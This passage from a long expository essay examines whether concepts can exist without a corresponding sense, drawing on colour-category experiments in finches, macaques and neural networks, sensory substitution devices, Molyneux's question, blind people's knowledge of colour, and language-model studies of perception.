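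Brightness may also have affected this result, because the paper colours, like real beaks, differed in brightness as well as hue. Caves and colleagues tested 18 birds with greys that matched the colours in brightness, and the birds also did better on some pairs near the supposed boundary. But the boundary predicted the colour results better than brightness contrast did, and some pairs with similar contrasts had different pass rates. Caves and colleagues conclude that brightness may contribute to the categories but cannot explain them alone.

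A second experiment used a related species, the Bengalese finch, which is black, brown and white and has no orange or red signal. In *Comparison of Categorical Color Perception in Two Estrildid Finches* (2020), the same group tested ten females with the same discs and found no sign of a category boundary. The Bengalese finches did better the more two colours differed in hue and brightness. Nobody had measured this species' receptors, but receptors vary very little among its close relatives. The two species therefore probably receive much the same information from the discs, but only the zebra finches divide it into categories.

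Evolution may have shaped the boundary to help zebra finches judge mates, but comparing two species is weak evidence for this because they also differ in many other ways. Zebra finches also perceive a range from blue to green categorically, although those colours have no known role in their signals. They discriminate colours within the blue and green categories better than colours within the orange and red ones, so use in signals might make a colour category sharper without being necessary for it to form.

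### What macaques share with people and what they don't

Macaques are a closer comparison with humans. They have nearly the same cones and similar visual areas in the brain, but no language. If this kind of visual system were enough to produce human colour categories, macaques should have them too.

To test this, Garside, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *The origin of color categories*, showed four macaques one of 64 evenly spaced hues in each trial, followed by a grey screen for less than a second. The monkey then saw four colours and received a reward only for looking at the exact match. The researchers analysed the animals' mistakes over 209,456 trials. If a monkey has a category centred on a typical green, its memory of a yellowish or bluish green should drift towards the typical one.

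A first analysis seemed to find two colour categories that all four monkeys shared, one centred on peach and the other on teal. English speakers had shown four in a similar task, roughly pink, orange, green and blue. But the monkeys' mistakes could also follow this pattern if the colour scale, which was meant to be evenly spaced, were uneven for them. If colours near teal look more alike to a monkey than the scale implies, the monkey will confuse them more often, even if it has no teal category.

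The two explanations predict different errors for pairs of neighbouring colours. Suppose colour A lies further from the centre of a category than colour B. If a monkey has a category, it might choose B in 20% of trials when shown A, but choose A in only 5% of trials when shown B. If it has an uneven scale with no category, both mistakes would be equally common, for example 15% each.

Garside and colleagues fitted models of both kinds to the data and compared them with the Akaike information criterion, a score for which lower is better:

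| Model | Macaques | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| No bias | 199,397 | 76,563 |
| Categories | 198,005 | 74,864 |
| Uneven scale | 196,792 | 75,585 |

The uneven scale best explained the monkeys' choices, while categories best explained the humans' choices. Garside and colleagues conclude that macaques share no colour categories with one another, and that vision alone does not give people their colour categories. Studies have found signs of colour categories in human infants, but the researchers note that these infants were several months old and had already been substantially exposed to their culture.

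One of the monkeys did seem to have a private colour category, centred on pea green. If so, an animal can form a colour category without language, and the method can detect one. But the only evidence is an asymmetry in one part of that monkey's data, and the uneven scale still fit the data better overall. The monkey also had a small lesion in its visual cortex, although the researchers showed the colours only in the intact half of its visual field.

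The comparison with people is also limited. Most of the human participants chose from a continuous ring of colours rather than from four options, and Garside and colleagues had only limited data from people on the monkeys' version of the task. They suggest that language helps people settle on the same categories, but macaques and humans also differ in other ways.

A follow-up suggests that experience can produce colour categories in monkeys. In *Color categories in macaque monkeys acquired through long-term engagement*, Feibes, Loggia and colleagues (2026) trained two macaques over nine years to associate the colours and shapes of twelve objects, which came in six hues. In a later matching task, each monkey showed between four and six category-like biases, compared with two in untrained animals. The exact locations of the biases differed between the two monkeys, even though both had learned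 the same objects. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from a conference abstract, and the modelling meant to distinguish categories from an uneven scale was inconclusive.

The finch and macaque results are both evidence against inferring colour categories directly from receptors. Two species with similar receptors can have different category boundaries, and perhaps so can two individuals with similar receptors and the same training. The difference between a camera and an eye is therefore a poor guide to where a model that uses the camera will draw its boundaries.

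### Colour borders in an object-recognition network

A well-known experiment tested whether pigeons' colour boundaries depend on the colours used in training. Researchers trained pigeons to match three colours, then showed them new ones to find the hues at which the birds switched from one match to another. When the researchers repeated the experiment with different training colours, the birds switched at much the same hues. *Swiping colors in virtual reality* notes that the macaque results cast doubt on such findings in animals.

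de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, applied the pigeon method to a network that had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 kinds of object. They kept its weights fixed and replaced only the last layer with a new classifier. This classifier learned to name the colour of a word in an image, using examples from a few narrow bands of hue. The researchers then tested it on every hue, moved the training bands slightly and started again.

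Suppose hues run from 0 to 10, and the network represents each with a single number. If that number rises evenly with hue, a classifier trained to tell hue 2 from hue 7 will put its border halfway, at 4.5, and one trained on 3 and 8 will put it at 5.5. But if the number stays low up to 4, jumps between 4 and 5, and then stays high, both classifiers will put the border in the jump. A border that stays in place when the training hues change therefore suggests that the network's representation changes sharply there.

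Most borders stayed roughly in place. De Vries and colleagues combined the results for four to nine training bands and found about seven regions of hue. The pattern overlapped by 74% with a simulation with fixed categories and by 48% with one in which the borders moved freely, but it differed significantly from both. Larger networks of the same type had borders in similar places. Ten people who did a similar matching task largely agreed with the network.

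An uneven colour scale could produce stable borders in a network, just as it produced apparent categories in macaques, because the network's activity will change quickly wherever the scale packs a large physical change into a short stretch. To separate the effect of the task from that of the images, de Vries and colleagues trained another network on the same photographs to distinguish natural from man-made scenes. It also had some stable borders, but they did not divide the hues as people do. Since both networks were trained on the same images and tested on the same hues, the scale alone cannot explain the difference.

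The experiment supports the idea that recognising objects can produce colour categories without any communication about colour. It is weaker evidence that a network would find human-like categories on its own, because its photographs and object labels came from people. We therefore can't infer from the agreement what would happen with hundreds of wavelength bands and no object labels.

### How models learn from many bands

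A hyperspectral image is a block of numbers with two dimensions for position and one for wavelength. Earth-observation foundation models learn from large collections of satellite images, some with about a dozen wavelength bands and others with hundreds. Many also use radar or repeated images of the same place. Labelled maps are scarcer than images, so developers usually begin with training that needs no labels.

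One common method is masking, as in the earlier DNA and infrared examples. The program hides many small pieces of the block at once, and the network predicts them. What the network has to learn depends on which pieces are hidden. Suppose a surface reflects 10% of the light at 700 nanometres and 30% at 720, and the program hides only the value at 710. A guess of 20% will be close, and the network can make it without representing anything about the material. If the program hides all the infrared bands across a wide area, the network can't rely on nearby values. It has to use relations between distant bands, such as the tendency of leaves to be dark in red light and bright in the near infrared, along with shapes and textures in the surroundings.

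Contrastive learning uses pairs of images instead. The program takes two images of the same place, perhaps from different seasons or sensors, and trains the network to give them similar embeddings while keeping other places apart. If $z_i$ is the embedding of one image and $z_{i'}$ that of its partner, a typical score is

$$L_i = -\log\frac{e^{s(z_i, z_{i'})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s(z_i, z_k)/\tau}}$$

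where $s$ measures similarity, $\tau$ is a constant and $k$ runs over the partner and the images of other places. The score is low when the partner is much more similar than the rest. If the pairs show fields in summer and winter, this rewards the network for treating a green crop and the bare soil that replaces it as alike. A network that fills in missing values has a strong reason to keep them apart. Two models could therefore receive the same bands from the same satellite and learn opposite groupings, as the two finches seem to divide the same colours differently.

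Developers often test a model's embeddings by fitting a probe to labels such as crop type, mineral or open water. A probe can split a smooth scale in two, so a high score does not show whether the model itself has a boundary at the edge of a labelled category.

### How to test for categories beyond the visible

The animal experiments suggest a better test. Researchers could start with the spectra $x_A$ and $x_B$ of two pale clay minerals that look alike to people but differ in the infrared. They could then calculate a series of mixtures:

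$$x(t) = (1-t)\,x_A + t\,x_B$$

As $t$ rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, each step changes the input by exactly the same amount. If $f$ is the function that turns a spectrum into an embedding, the distance the embedding moves at each step is

$$d(t) = \lVert f(x(t+0.1)) - f(x(t)) \rVert$$

In a model without categories, each step might move the embedding by roughly the same distance. If nine steps moved it by about 1 unit and the step from 0.4 to 0.5 moved it by 6, there would be a candidate boundary between 0.4 and 0.5. This larger movement would correspond to the zebra finches' improvement between colours 5 and 6.

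Any network would show some unevenness, since even random weights can stretch one part of a series and squeeze another. Researchers would need to run the same series through an untrained network, separately trained copies of the model and models with other training objectives. They should also measure the steps in units of the camera's noise, as the finch researchers did with receptor noise. If a boundary appeared in every trained copy but not in the untrained network, the scale would be an unlikely explanation.

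Researchers could also run a version of the macaque test on a model that fills in missing values. They could hide part of the spectrum of a mixture with 40% of mineral B and see what the model fills in. If the result looked like a mixture with 25%, and mixtures with less than 25% also shifted towards that point, the model's errors would tend towards a central value, as a person's do in the colour-matching task. The same shift might only reflect which mixtures were most common in the training images, so the researchers would have to compare the model with a plain statistical prediction from those images.

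To look for unnamed groupings, researchers could repeat this for thousands of pairs of materials and collect the boundaries that match no entry in a mineral library or land-cover map. Geologists and botanists could then examine samples from both sides of each boundary. If a boundary fell at a known change in water content, it would mark a difference that people cannot see but have already named. If the specialists could not explain a boundary, researchers would need to run the same kinds of check on it as on the DNA-fragment pattern in the earlier blood-sample example, using a second camera instead of other hospitals.

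## What happens when people and animals are given a new sense

Researchers who look for unfamiliar categories in a model can study only its outputs and internal activity. A person given a new source of input can also describe it and learn about it from a teacher. Sensory substitution devices deliver a familiar kind of information through a different sense, such as a picture through the skin. Sensory augmentation devices deliver information that the species has no sense for, such as the direction of magnetic north. Researchers have also changed the signals from the eye, using added genes, lasers and special lenses.

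Any of these may give the subject a new ability to tell things apart, a new experience or a new concept, and each of these outcomes needs different evidence. Choosing correctly more often than chance shows that the subject can tell things apart. The main evidence for a new experience is what people report. To have a new concept, the subject must meet the three conditions for having one, which include using the grouping when the device is off.

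### Pictures on the skin and in sound

In the late 1960s, Paul Bach-y-Rita and colleagues built a device that turned the picture from a television camera into a pattern of touch. *Vision substitution by tactile image projection* (1969) presents it as both a practical aid for blind people and a way to study how the nervous system processes signals. The user sat in a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of 400 small vibrators in its back. Each one buzzed when its part of the picture was bright. The user aimed the camera by turning two wheels.

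*Seeing with the skin* (White, Saunders and colleagues, 1970) reported tests with 30 blind people and more than 50 blindfolded sighted people. People asked to identify a circle, square or triangle with a fixed camera and no feedback still scored close to chance after 60 trials. With feedback, they reached 60% correct after 54 trials and took about six seconds per trial. When they could also move the camera, they made no mistakes in the third block of 18 trials and took a second or less each time.

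Seven people who had been blind from birth each practised for more than 40 hours and learned to identify about 25 objects, including a coffee cup and a telephone. A new object could take them 15 minutes to identify, but by its fifth appearance they often needed only 10 seconds. Later objects took less time than earlier ones. They could also describe how objects were arranged on a table when one partly hid another.

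People described feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed, but objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. White and colleagues suggested that a signal seems to come from a stable outside world when it changes in step with the user's own movements. Experienced users could judge the direction of stripes with the camera still, but they needed to move it to tell which edge of a tilted board was nearer.

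Deroy and Auvray (2012), in *Reading the World through the Skin and Ears*, warn that the claim about objects "out there" rests mostly on such descriptions, and that the one philosophers quote most often came from a philosophy student. But some behaviour fits the descriptions. A few users ducked when someone turned the zoom lever and the image on their backs suddenly grew.

One of the experienced blind users was a psychologist who had taught students for years that an object's image grows as the object comes closer. When he felt this happen on his back, it struck him as a discovery. But he could explain the relationship and reason with it before then, so the device gave him a new experience of something he already had a concept of.

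A later device, the vOICe, turns pictures into sound. It scans a picture from left to right, giving higher points a higher pitch and brighter points a louder sound, so a bright line that slopes up to the right becomes a rising tone. Deroy and Auvray report that trained users can point at objects and recognise them, although the code is largely arbitrary. In one study, blindfolded sighted users said the experience was more like seeing when they located an object and more like hearing when they identified it. Some compared it to sonar. The question may have influenced their answers, so these reports cannot settle which sense they were using.

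Blind people who echolocate with tongue clicks get similar information without a device. In 2021, Norman, Thaler and colleagues reported on a ten-week course that taught this skill to 12 blind and 14 sighted people. Both groups got better at judging the size and orientation of objects and at finding their way through virtual mazes. They learned to distinguish echoes that had always reached their ears. Before the course they had little reason to use the differences, much like a network whose task never rewards it for using the infrared band.

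### A sense of north

The *feelSpace* belt, developed at the University of Osnabrück, contains a compass and a ring of vibrators. The vibrator closest to magnetic north buzzes, so when the wearer turns right, the buzzing moves left around the waist. In 2005, Nagel and colleagues reported that perception of space changed markedly for two of four people who wore a belt for six weeks.

In *Learning New Sensorimotor Contingencies*, König, Schumann and colleagues (2016) followed nine people who wore a belt during all waking hours for seven weeks. A control group of five practised finding their way outdoors for the same amount of time without a belt. Each week the participants rated statements about their awareness of where places lay. The wearers' ratings rose by an average of 0.11 points a week on a five-point scale, while the control group's barely changed. One wearer wrote that space was "getting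 wider and deeper". Eight of the nine reported a new sense of spatial relations. They felt that streets, buildings and their own homes lay in particular directions, but did not describe perceiving a magnetic field.

Their performance did not clearly improve. In the main behavioural test, participants walked a winding path while remembering numbers, then tried to return to the start. Before training, both groups did worse with the belt signal than without it. After training, the wearers did better with it, but none of the differences was statistically significant. With only 14 people, the test could easily have missed a modest benefit. The ratings may also reflect expectation, because the control group wore no belt during training and the wearers knew they were supposed to be acquiring a new sense. A control group with belts that buzzed in random directions would have shown how much of the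 change came from expectation.

A larger study, *Improved Spatial Knowledge Acquisition through Sensory Augmentation* (Schmidt, König and colleagues, 2023), found a benefit in behaviour. It compared 27 people who trained with the belt for six weeks with 26 people who had neither the belt nor the training. Both groups then explored a virtual town for two and a half hours, and the belt group learned the town's compass directions and layout more accurately. However, six weeks of paying attention to navigation might have helped the belt group even without the signal, and this comparison cannot separate the two effects.

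*Sensory augmentation* (2017) describes a test that depends less on what people say about their experience. Blindfolded participants sat on a rotating chair and heard a sound that indicated magnetic north. The experimenters altered the signal so that a real turn of 180 degrees sounded like one of 90 or 360 degrees. After training, the participants' sense of how far they had turned shrank or stretched accordingly, even with the sound off. If they had only been interpreting the sound as a clue, they would have had no reason to make this error without it.

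The belt gave its wearers constant access to a direction, but they all knew what north was beforehand. It also worked like the compasses people use. A belt that copied the robin's compass would distinguish poleward from equatorward, but not north from south. A wearer who crossed the magnetic equator would have to learn to group directions in a way few people do, though even that grouping can be explained briefly.

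Other devices let people feel electromagnetic fields. *The future of sensory substitution, addition, and expansion via haptic devices* describes people who have small magnets in their fingertips. The magnets tug at nearby nerves when the finger approaches a power transformer, and people report that this feels like touching an invisible bubble whose shape they can explore by hand. They can also notice the fields around ordinary appliances. The reports do not show how accurately they can distinguish one field from another.

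Experiments on animals can measure discrimination more directly, although they provide no reports of experience. In 2013, Eric Thomson and colleagues fitted rats with infrared detectors connected to electrodes in the part of the brain that processes touch from the whiskers. A stronger infrared signal produced more frequent pulses. The rats had to find which of several ports was emitting infrared light. At first they rubbed their faces, as if something had touched their whiskers. After about a month of training, they swept their heads from side to side to search for the source and usually chose correctly. They had learned to use a signal that rats' eyes don't provide, but the task required only one response to it.

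### New signals from the eye

Adding a photopigment to an animal's eye can allow it to distinguish some lights that previously looked identical to it. Mice normally have two cone pigments. In 2007, Jacobs, Nathans and colleagues described mice with the gene for a third, human pigment. After many thousands of trials, some females with all three pigments could distinguish lights that ordinary mice confused, so a brain that had evolved with two pigments could use a third. It is less clear how the mice did this. They may have seen a new colour, or they may have noticed a speckled pattern, because an even patch of light excites the old and new cones differently.

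Two years later, Mancuso and colleagues used a virus to add a pigment gene to the eyes of two adult squirrel monkeys born red-green colour-blind. About 20 weeks after treatment, the monkeys began to find coloured patterns they had previously missed. They improved at about the time the new pigment became plentiful, which suggests that existing brain circuits could use the signal without a long period of learning. Researchers would have to test for sharp boundaries, as they did with the finches, to find out whether the monkeys also gained colour categories.

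Infrared contact lenses leave the eye's receptors unchanged. In 2025, Tian Xue's group in China described lenses containing nanoparticles that absorb near-infrared light and give off visible light. Wearers could detect flashing infrared signals, and a later version of the lens turned three infrared wavelengths into three colours, one of which was green. A wearer can notice an infrared lamp that was invisible before, but may be unable to tell it from a green lamp by colour. The lens can therefore remove some distinctions between lights while adding others.

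A laser experiment produced a colour that no ordinary light can produce. The sensitivity curve of the eye's middle-wavelength (M) cones overlaps with those of the other two cone types, so no real spectrum $x$ in the earlier equation $c = Qx$ gives a response from M cones alone.

Fong, Doyle and colleagues (2025), in *Novel color via stimulation of individual photoreceptors at population scale*, tried to get around this by aiming light at individual cells. They mapped the types of 1,000 to 2,000 cones in a small patch of each participant's retina. The equipment then tracked the eye's movements and delivered 100,000 tiny laser pulses a second. If all the light landed on M cones, the participant would see a colour that the researchers call "olo".

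Five people made 222 colour matches. They had to add white to olo before it matched a single-wavelength light. Single-wavelength lights are the most saturated colours that ordinary light can produce, so a colour that needs diluting to match them must lie outside the normal range. When the researchers aimed each pulse two cells away from its target, people saw roughly the laser's normal colour instead. Even in the main experiment, the researchers estimated that neighbouring cones caught about two thirds of the light.

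Participants gave olo the maximum saturation rating of 4, compared with an average of 2.9 for single-wavelength lights of similar hue. They described it as "teal", "green" or "blue-greenish". The matches and ratings together support the claim that olo is a new experience, but the names suggest that people placed it at the extreme end of a familiar category. They also learn nothing new about their surroundings from seeing olo, because no ordinary light in front of the eye produces this pattern of responses. In LaValle's terms, it is a reading with an empty class of states. The rats' infrared detectors did give them information about the world, whatever the signals felt like to them.

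### Molyneux's question

In 1688 the Irish scholar William Molyneux wrote to the philosopher John Locke about a man born blind who had learned to tell a globe from a cube by touch. He asked whether the man, if he gained his sight, could say which was which just by looking. The experiments mostly test whether people can match two objects, but Matthen and Cohen (2024) point out in *Molyneux's question about perceptual knowledge* that the question was also about what the man would know.

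Held and colleagues carried out the best-known test in 2011, with five patients in India aged 8 to 17 who had been blind from birth. Within two days of an operation on the first eye, the patients saw or felt a shape made of toy blocks and then had to pick it out from a pair. They averaged 98% when they felt both the sample and the pair, and 92% when they saw both. When they felt the sample and saw the pair, they averaged 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Three of the patients took the test again later with new shapes and had clearly improved, one of them after only five days, without any special training.

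The patients might have achieved their high visual score by matching similar arrangements of edges and corners, without seeing the shapes as solid. *Investigating what felt shapes look like* takes Molyneux to be asking about shapes that the person sees clearly, and questions whether this experiment shows that the answer is no. If the patients could not yet see the shapes properly, their failure reveals little about whether touch and sight represent shape in the same way.

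Maimon, Netzer and colleagues (2023), in *Testing geometry and 3D perception in children following vision restoring cataract-removal surgery*, tested children in Ethiopia four to six days after surgery. Two boys who had been born with cataracts in both eyes each matched touch to sight in nine trials out of ten. A child who guessed would do that well about once in 93 attempts. A third boy got six out of ten, but he had been born with a cataract in only one eye and so was not new to sight. The two high scores do not contradict the earlier result, because the boys had already had several days to learn. *The size-weight illusion is unimpaired* (2021) cites another patient who could match touch to sight within three days.

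Combining the senses to make a better estimate takes longer. Suppose sight and touch each give an independent estimate of an object's size, with typical errors $\sigma_v$ and $\sigma_t$. If a person gives the more reliable sense the right amount of extra weight, the error of the combined estimate is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_v^2\,\sigma_t^2}{\sigma_v^2 + \sigma_t^2}}$$

Senna, Andres and colleagues (2021), in *Development of multisensory integration following prolonged early-onset visual deprivation*, found that people who gained sight late began to combine vision and touch soon after surgery, and that some reached the best possible level within years. At that level, two senses that are each off by 10 millimetres would together be off by about 7. People's progress depended on experience and on how sharply they could see.

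The newly hatched chicks described earlier linked touch and sight at once, but they only had to tell smooth from bumpy. For human patients and more complex shapes, the evidence favours a short period of learning over instant recognition. The patients already had a concept of shape from touch, so they did not need a new one, but they had to learn what familiar shapes looked like.

### Perceiving or reading

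Deroy and Auvray draw a similar conclusion about substitution devices. They think using one is more like reading than perceiving. A child who learns to read already understands speech, so she learns to connect marks on a page to words she knows, and with practice the connection becomes automatic. The marks give her a second route to the meanings of those words, which depends on the route through hearing. On their account, a person who uses the vOICe likewise learns to connect sounds with objects and spatial relations he already understands. For example, he can recognise a right angle through the device because he knows what a right angle is.

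They give several reasons for preferring this account. Training often includes explicit lessons in the code, which people do not need in order to start seeing or hearing. Users remain slower and less accurate than people who rely on a natural sense, and nobody has shown that users can track several objects at once. Their learning also transfers better to new objects from a category used in training than to objects from other categories, which suggests that knowledge of the categories helps them.

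One objection to comparing device use with reading is that some people improve without explicit lessons. Deroy and Auvray answer that some children also work out parts of a written code themselves. Another objection is that infants' senses also develop with experience, so a need for practice does not distinguish reading from perceiving. Supporters of the sensorimotor theory, which holds that perceiving depends on mastering how signals change with movement, see training with a device as this kind of learning. The dental-chair experiments support their view, because users did much better when they controlled the camera, whereas readers do not need to move a page to understand a word.

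Deroy and Auvray accept that the comparison with reading suits picture-to-sound devices better than tactile ones. A square on the skin has the same shape as the square in front of the camera, but a written word usually looks nothing like what it refers to. The rotating-chair experiment also fits the comparison poorly, because its participants' sense of their own movement changed and stayed changed even without the signal.

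Brain scans have not settled whether blind users of these devices are seeing. Their visual cortex is often active, which some researchers take as a sign that they are. But *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023) reports that sounds of different kinds of object also produce distinguishable activity there in sighted people, so the visual cortex may have had access to such information before any training.

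Both sides can accept that users learn to make distinctions, but they disagree about what users experience and how much the learning depends on users' existing concepts. The most revealing experiment on foreign concepts would use objects that people could not classify beforehand, but Deroy and Auvray know of no study that tested users on completely novel kinds of object.

### What a device leaves out

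These experiments make it unlikely that a missing sense, by itself, prevents people from learning a distinction. Within hours to weeks, adults and rats learned to use unfamiliar signals delivered through skin, ears or electrodes. The people who designed the devices had no special knowledge of how the brain would decode these signals, but they knew what north, infrared light or a camera image was before they built anything, and they chose which part of it to pass on.

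Like the vegetation index, such a translation is usually coarser than the instrument's reading. The belt in König and colleagues' study had 30 vibrators, so it could indicate north only to within about 12 degrees. The dental chair reduced a television picture to 400 points, each either on or off.

Suppose an engineer wants people to feel spectra with 224 bands but has room for only ten vibrators, so she has each one convey the average of about 22 neighbouring bands. If two minerals differ only in one band, where one reflects 40% of the light and the other 29%, their averages differ by half a percentage point, and nobody would feel it. She would have no reason to give that band its own vibrator unless she already knew about the difference.

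A trained model could make that choice for her. Researchers could take a feature that specialists cannot explain and make a wristband buzz whenever it is active. The wearer could then sort samples correctly at once, but so could someone watching a lamp that lit up for the same feature. To show that she had acquired the concept, she would have to take off the wristband and predict which new samples would set it off, based on where they were collected, how they had formed or what other instruments recorded. None of the substitution or augmentation experiments described here gave participants this test.

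## Having a concept without having the sense

Belts, lenses and electrodes gave people and animals signals they had lacked. Premise 4 concerns people who never receive such signals, and it holds that humans lack concepts for differences they do not perceive. The premise has exceptions, since humans have a concept of the ultraviolet marks on flowers without seeing them. This example doesn't show how common the exceptions are or what makes them possible, and some philosophers had serious reasons to expect them to be rare.

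### Locke's blind man and Hume's missing shade

In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), John Locke described a studious blind man who used books and friends to learn what the names of colours meant. One day the man announced that he understood scarlet. When a friend asked what it was, he said it was like the sound of a trumpet. For Locke, a colour is a simple idea, with no parts, so nobody can build it from other ideas by definition. He thought only the eyes could supply it, whereas people also get shape from touch. According to Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Locke thought that a blind person could learn the shape of an unfamiliar statue from a description, but not its colour. He also thought that a blind person who had learned to call marigolds yellow might suppose that the word referred to their texture.

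David Hume turned this into a general rule in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). His copy principle is that every simple idea copies an earlier impression, such as a sensation. People can think of a golden mountain without having seen one, but only by combining ideas they already have.

Hume then gave a counterexample to his own rule. A man has seen every shade of blue except one, and someone lays the others in front of him from darkest to lightest. Hume thought the man would notice a larger step at the gap and could imagine the missing shade. Hume considered the case too unusual to give up the rule over.

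The example shows that relations among known things can specify an unknown one. A person born blind has no shades to start from, but can still learn from other people that red is close to orange and far from green. Such relations do not identify the colours on their own. Suppose every hue has an angle on a colour circle, and the difference between hues $a$ and $b$ is the shorter way round:

$$d(a,b) = \min(|a-b|,\ 360-|a-b|)$$

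If we add 90 degrees to every hue, the differences between hues stay the same, so someone who knew only those differences could not tell which position was red. But people also learn that blood is red and grass is green, and such facts fix the positions.

### The bat and the colour scientist

Two later thought experiments also seem to support premise 4. In "What Is It Like to Be a Bat?" (1974), Thomas Nagel argued that a person who imagines hanging upside down and catching insects in her mouth learns only what it would be like for her to behave like a bat, not what it is like for the bat. Nagel concluded that there are facts humans could never comprehend, but he meant facts about how echolocation feels rather than concepts we couldn't grasp. Researchers have found out which objects bats treat as alike by playing them artificial echoes, without knowing how the echoes feel.

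Frank Jackson's "Epiphenomenal Qualia" (1982) introduced Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision. When she leaves and sees something red, she seems to learn something new. If so, Jackson argued, the physical facts were not all the facts. Some critics reply that Mary gains abilities, such as recognising and imagining red, but learns no new fact. Others think she gains a new concept of a fact she already knew. Jackson later gave up the argument.

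All of these views are compatible with what Mary could do in the room. Given the reflectance of an unfamiliar fabric, she could predict that people would call it red. She could combine the ideas of red and dim light to predict that the fabric would look almost black at night. She could also apply "red" to a tomato she had never seen. She therefore met all three conditions for having a concept of red, although she could not pick out a red thing by looking at it and did not know what red looks like.

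Mary is fictional and knows far more than any real person. People blind from birth provide a better test, because they learn about colour the way other people learn about most things, by talking and working things out.

### What people born blind know about colour

Kim, Elli and Bedny gave 20 adults who had been blind from birth, and 20 sighted adults, cards with the names of 30 animals. The participants sorted the cards into piles of animals with similar shapes, then did the same for skin texture and for colour. The researchers compared how often each group put any two animals in the same pile. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, with an index that rises when people use few words and agree on them:

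| | Ease of description (index) | Correlation between blind and sighted groups |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 |
| Texture | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 |

Blind and sighted people agreed least about animals' colour. Colour is the easiest property to describe, so they should have agreed most about it if blind people learned about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is. This works well for shape, because most land mammals have four legs, but badly for colour, because animals as different as polar bears, swans and sheep are all white.

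The mistakes support this explanation. When asked which of a wolf, a gorilla and a bear has the most different shape, 70% of sighted participants chose the wolf, while 63% of blind participants chose the gorilla, the answer you would expect from someone thinking about types of animal. Half of the blind participants believed that hippos have fur. Blind participants were also more likely than sighted ones to say that sharks have scales, which is correct, although the scales are too fine to see easily.

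Another possible explanation for the poor agreement on colour is that sighted people's language is a poor guide to it. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a reply to the study, Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) argued this about animal colours.

The low figure for colour is weak support for Locke, because the sorting task mainly measured whether people knew the colours of particular things. A sighted person who doesn't know what colour a wombat is still has the concept of colour. A later study, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), also tested what people understand about how colour works. Judy Kim summarised the results in posts reprinted in *theories of color among blind people* (2021). Blind adults often disagreed about the usual colours of familiar objects, such as strawberries.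 But for unfamiliar objects, they made the same predictions as sighted people, based on whether the object was natural or man-made and whether its colour mattered to its function. They also knew, for example, that two bananas are more likely to share a colour than two cars.

Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours each of 60 man-made objects was likely to have. The objects came in pairs with similar shapes, such as a fairy tale book and an instruction manual. On average, a blind participant's answers correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, compared with 0.72 for another sighted person's. Blind and sighted participants both gave higher numbers when colour helps an object serve its purpose. One blind participant explained that fairy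 tale books are for children and that colours catch a child's attention. The participant had never perceived colour and inferred it from the book's purpose, which goes well beyond repeating a phrase.

Colour may still play a smaller part in blind people's thinking. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* reports that most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when sorting them into groups. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that people who became blind early in life also judge red heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people do. Evidently, people can share a concept without using it equally often or for the same purposes.

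### Learning about the senses from text

Blind people can still hear and touch, and may draw on those senses to understand sight. A language model trained only on text has no senses. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh et al., 2023) tested how much information about perception language contains by asking GPT models to rate the similarity of pairs of colours, pitches, volumes, consonants, tastes and timbres. The models' ratings correlated significantly with people's in all six cases. From the models' ratings alone, the researchers could reconstruct the colour wheel and the spiral on which notes an octave apart lie close together.

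The colour result is less surprising than it sounds, because the models received each colour as a standard code for its amounts of red, green and blue, which is itself a kind of sensor reading. A model could partly estimate how similar two colours are by comparing these numbers, though it would still have to learn from text how the numbers relate to what people find similar.

Language models do worse on questions about bodily experience. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023) found that they matched human ratings of words well on emotion and on how easy something is to picture, but much less well on the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues reported the same pattern in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, and found the closest match on properties unrelated to the senses or movement. Larger models have narrowed the gap. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language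 Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that GPT-4 came close to human ratings of how strongly words are associated with each sense, but every model was further from the human raters than the raters were from one another.

*The Grounding Gap* (2026) repeated two experiments in which people list the properties of concepts, this time with 21 language models. It also found a large and consistent gap between models and people in how they ground abstract concepts in experience. But when the researchers applied sparse autoencoders to Google's Gemma models, they found internal features related to the senses, bodily states and social life, so missing information is unlikely to fully explain the gap.

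Hauptman and colleagues also gave their colour task to a text-only version of GPT-4. Its answers correlated at about 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted people. On the differences within pairs of objects, it agreed with blind people (0.60) but not significantly with sighted people (0.23). With only 30 pairs, this contrast may be due to chance. When asked about instruction manuals, the model began its explanation with "Most I've seen", although it had seen none. It had learned how sighted people justify such answers, so its explanation is poor evidence of how it reached its answer.

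A model trained on text and a person born blind both learn about colour from people who can see it. These studies are therefore strong evidence that an individual can acquire a concept without the sense, but they do not show that a whole community could do so. A model trained on data that no human perceives has no people with the relevant sense to learn from.

### Concepts that nobody got from a sense

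Physicists have formed concepts of things that no one could sense. When some atomic nuclei decay, they give off an electron. In the 1920s, physicists knew how much energy such a nucleus lost, but the electron usually carried away less, and the amount varied between decays. In 1930 Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an undetected particle carried away the rest. Physicists now call it the neutrino, and Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines first detected it in 1956.

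For 26 years, then, physicists could reason about neutrinos even though no sense or instrument had detected them. They could reuse the idea for other kinds of decay, combine it with ideas about mass and spin, and apply it to particles inside the sun. They understood the neutrino through its relations to things they could measure, much as the man in Hume's example knows the missing shade by its place in a series.

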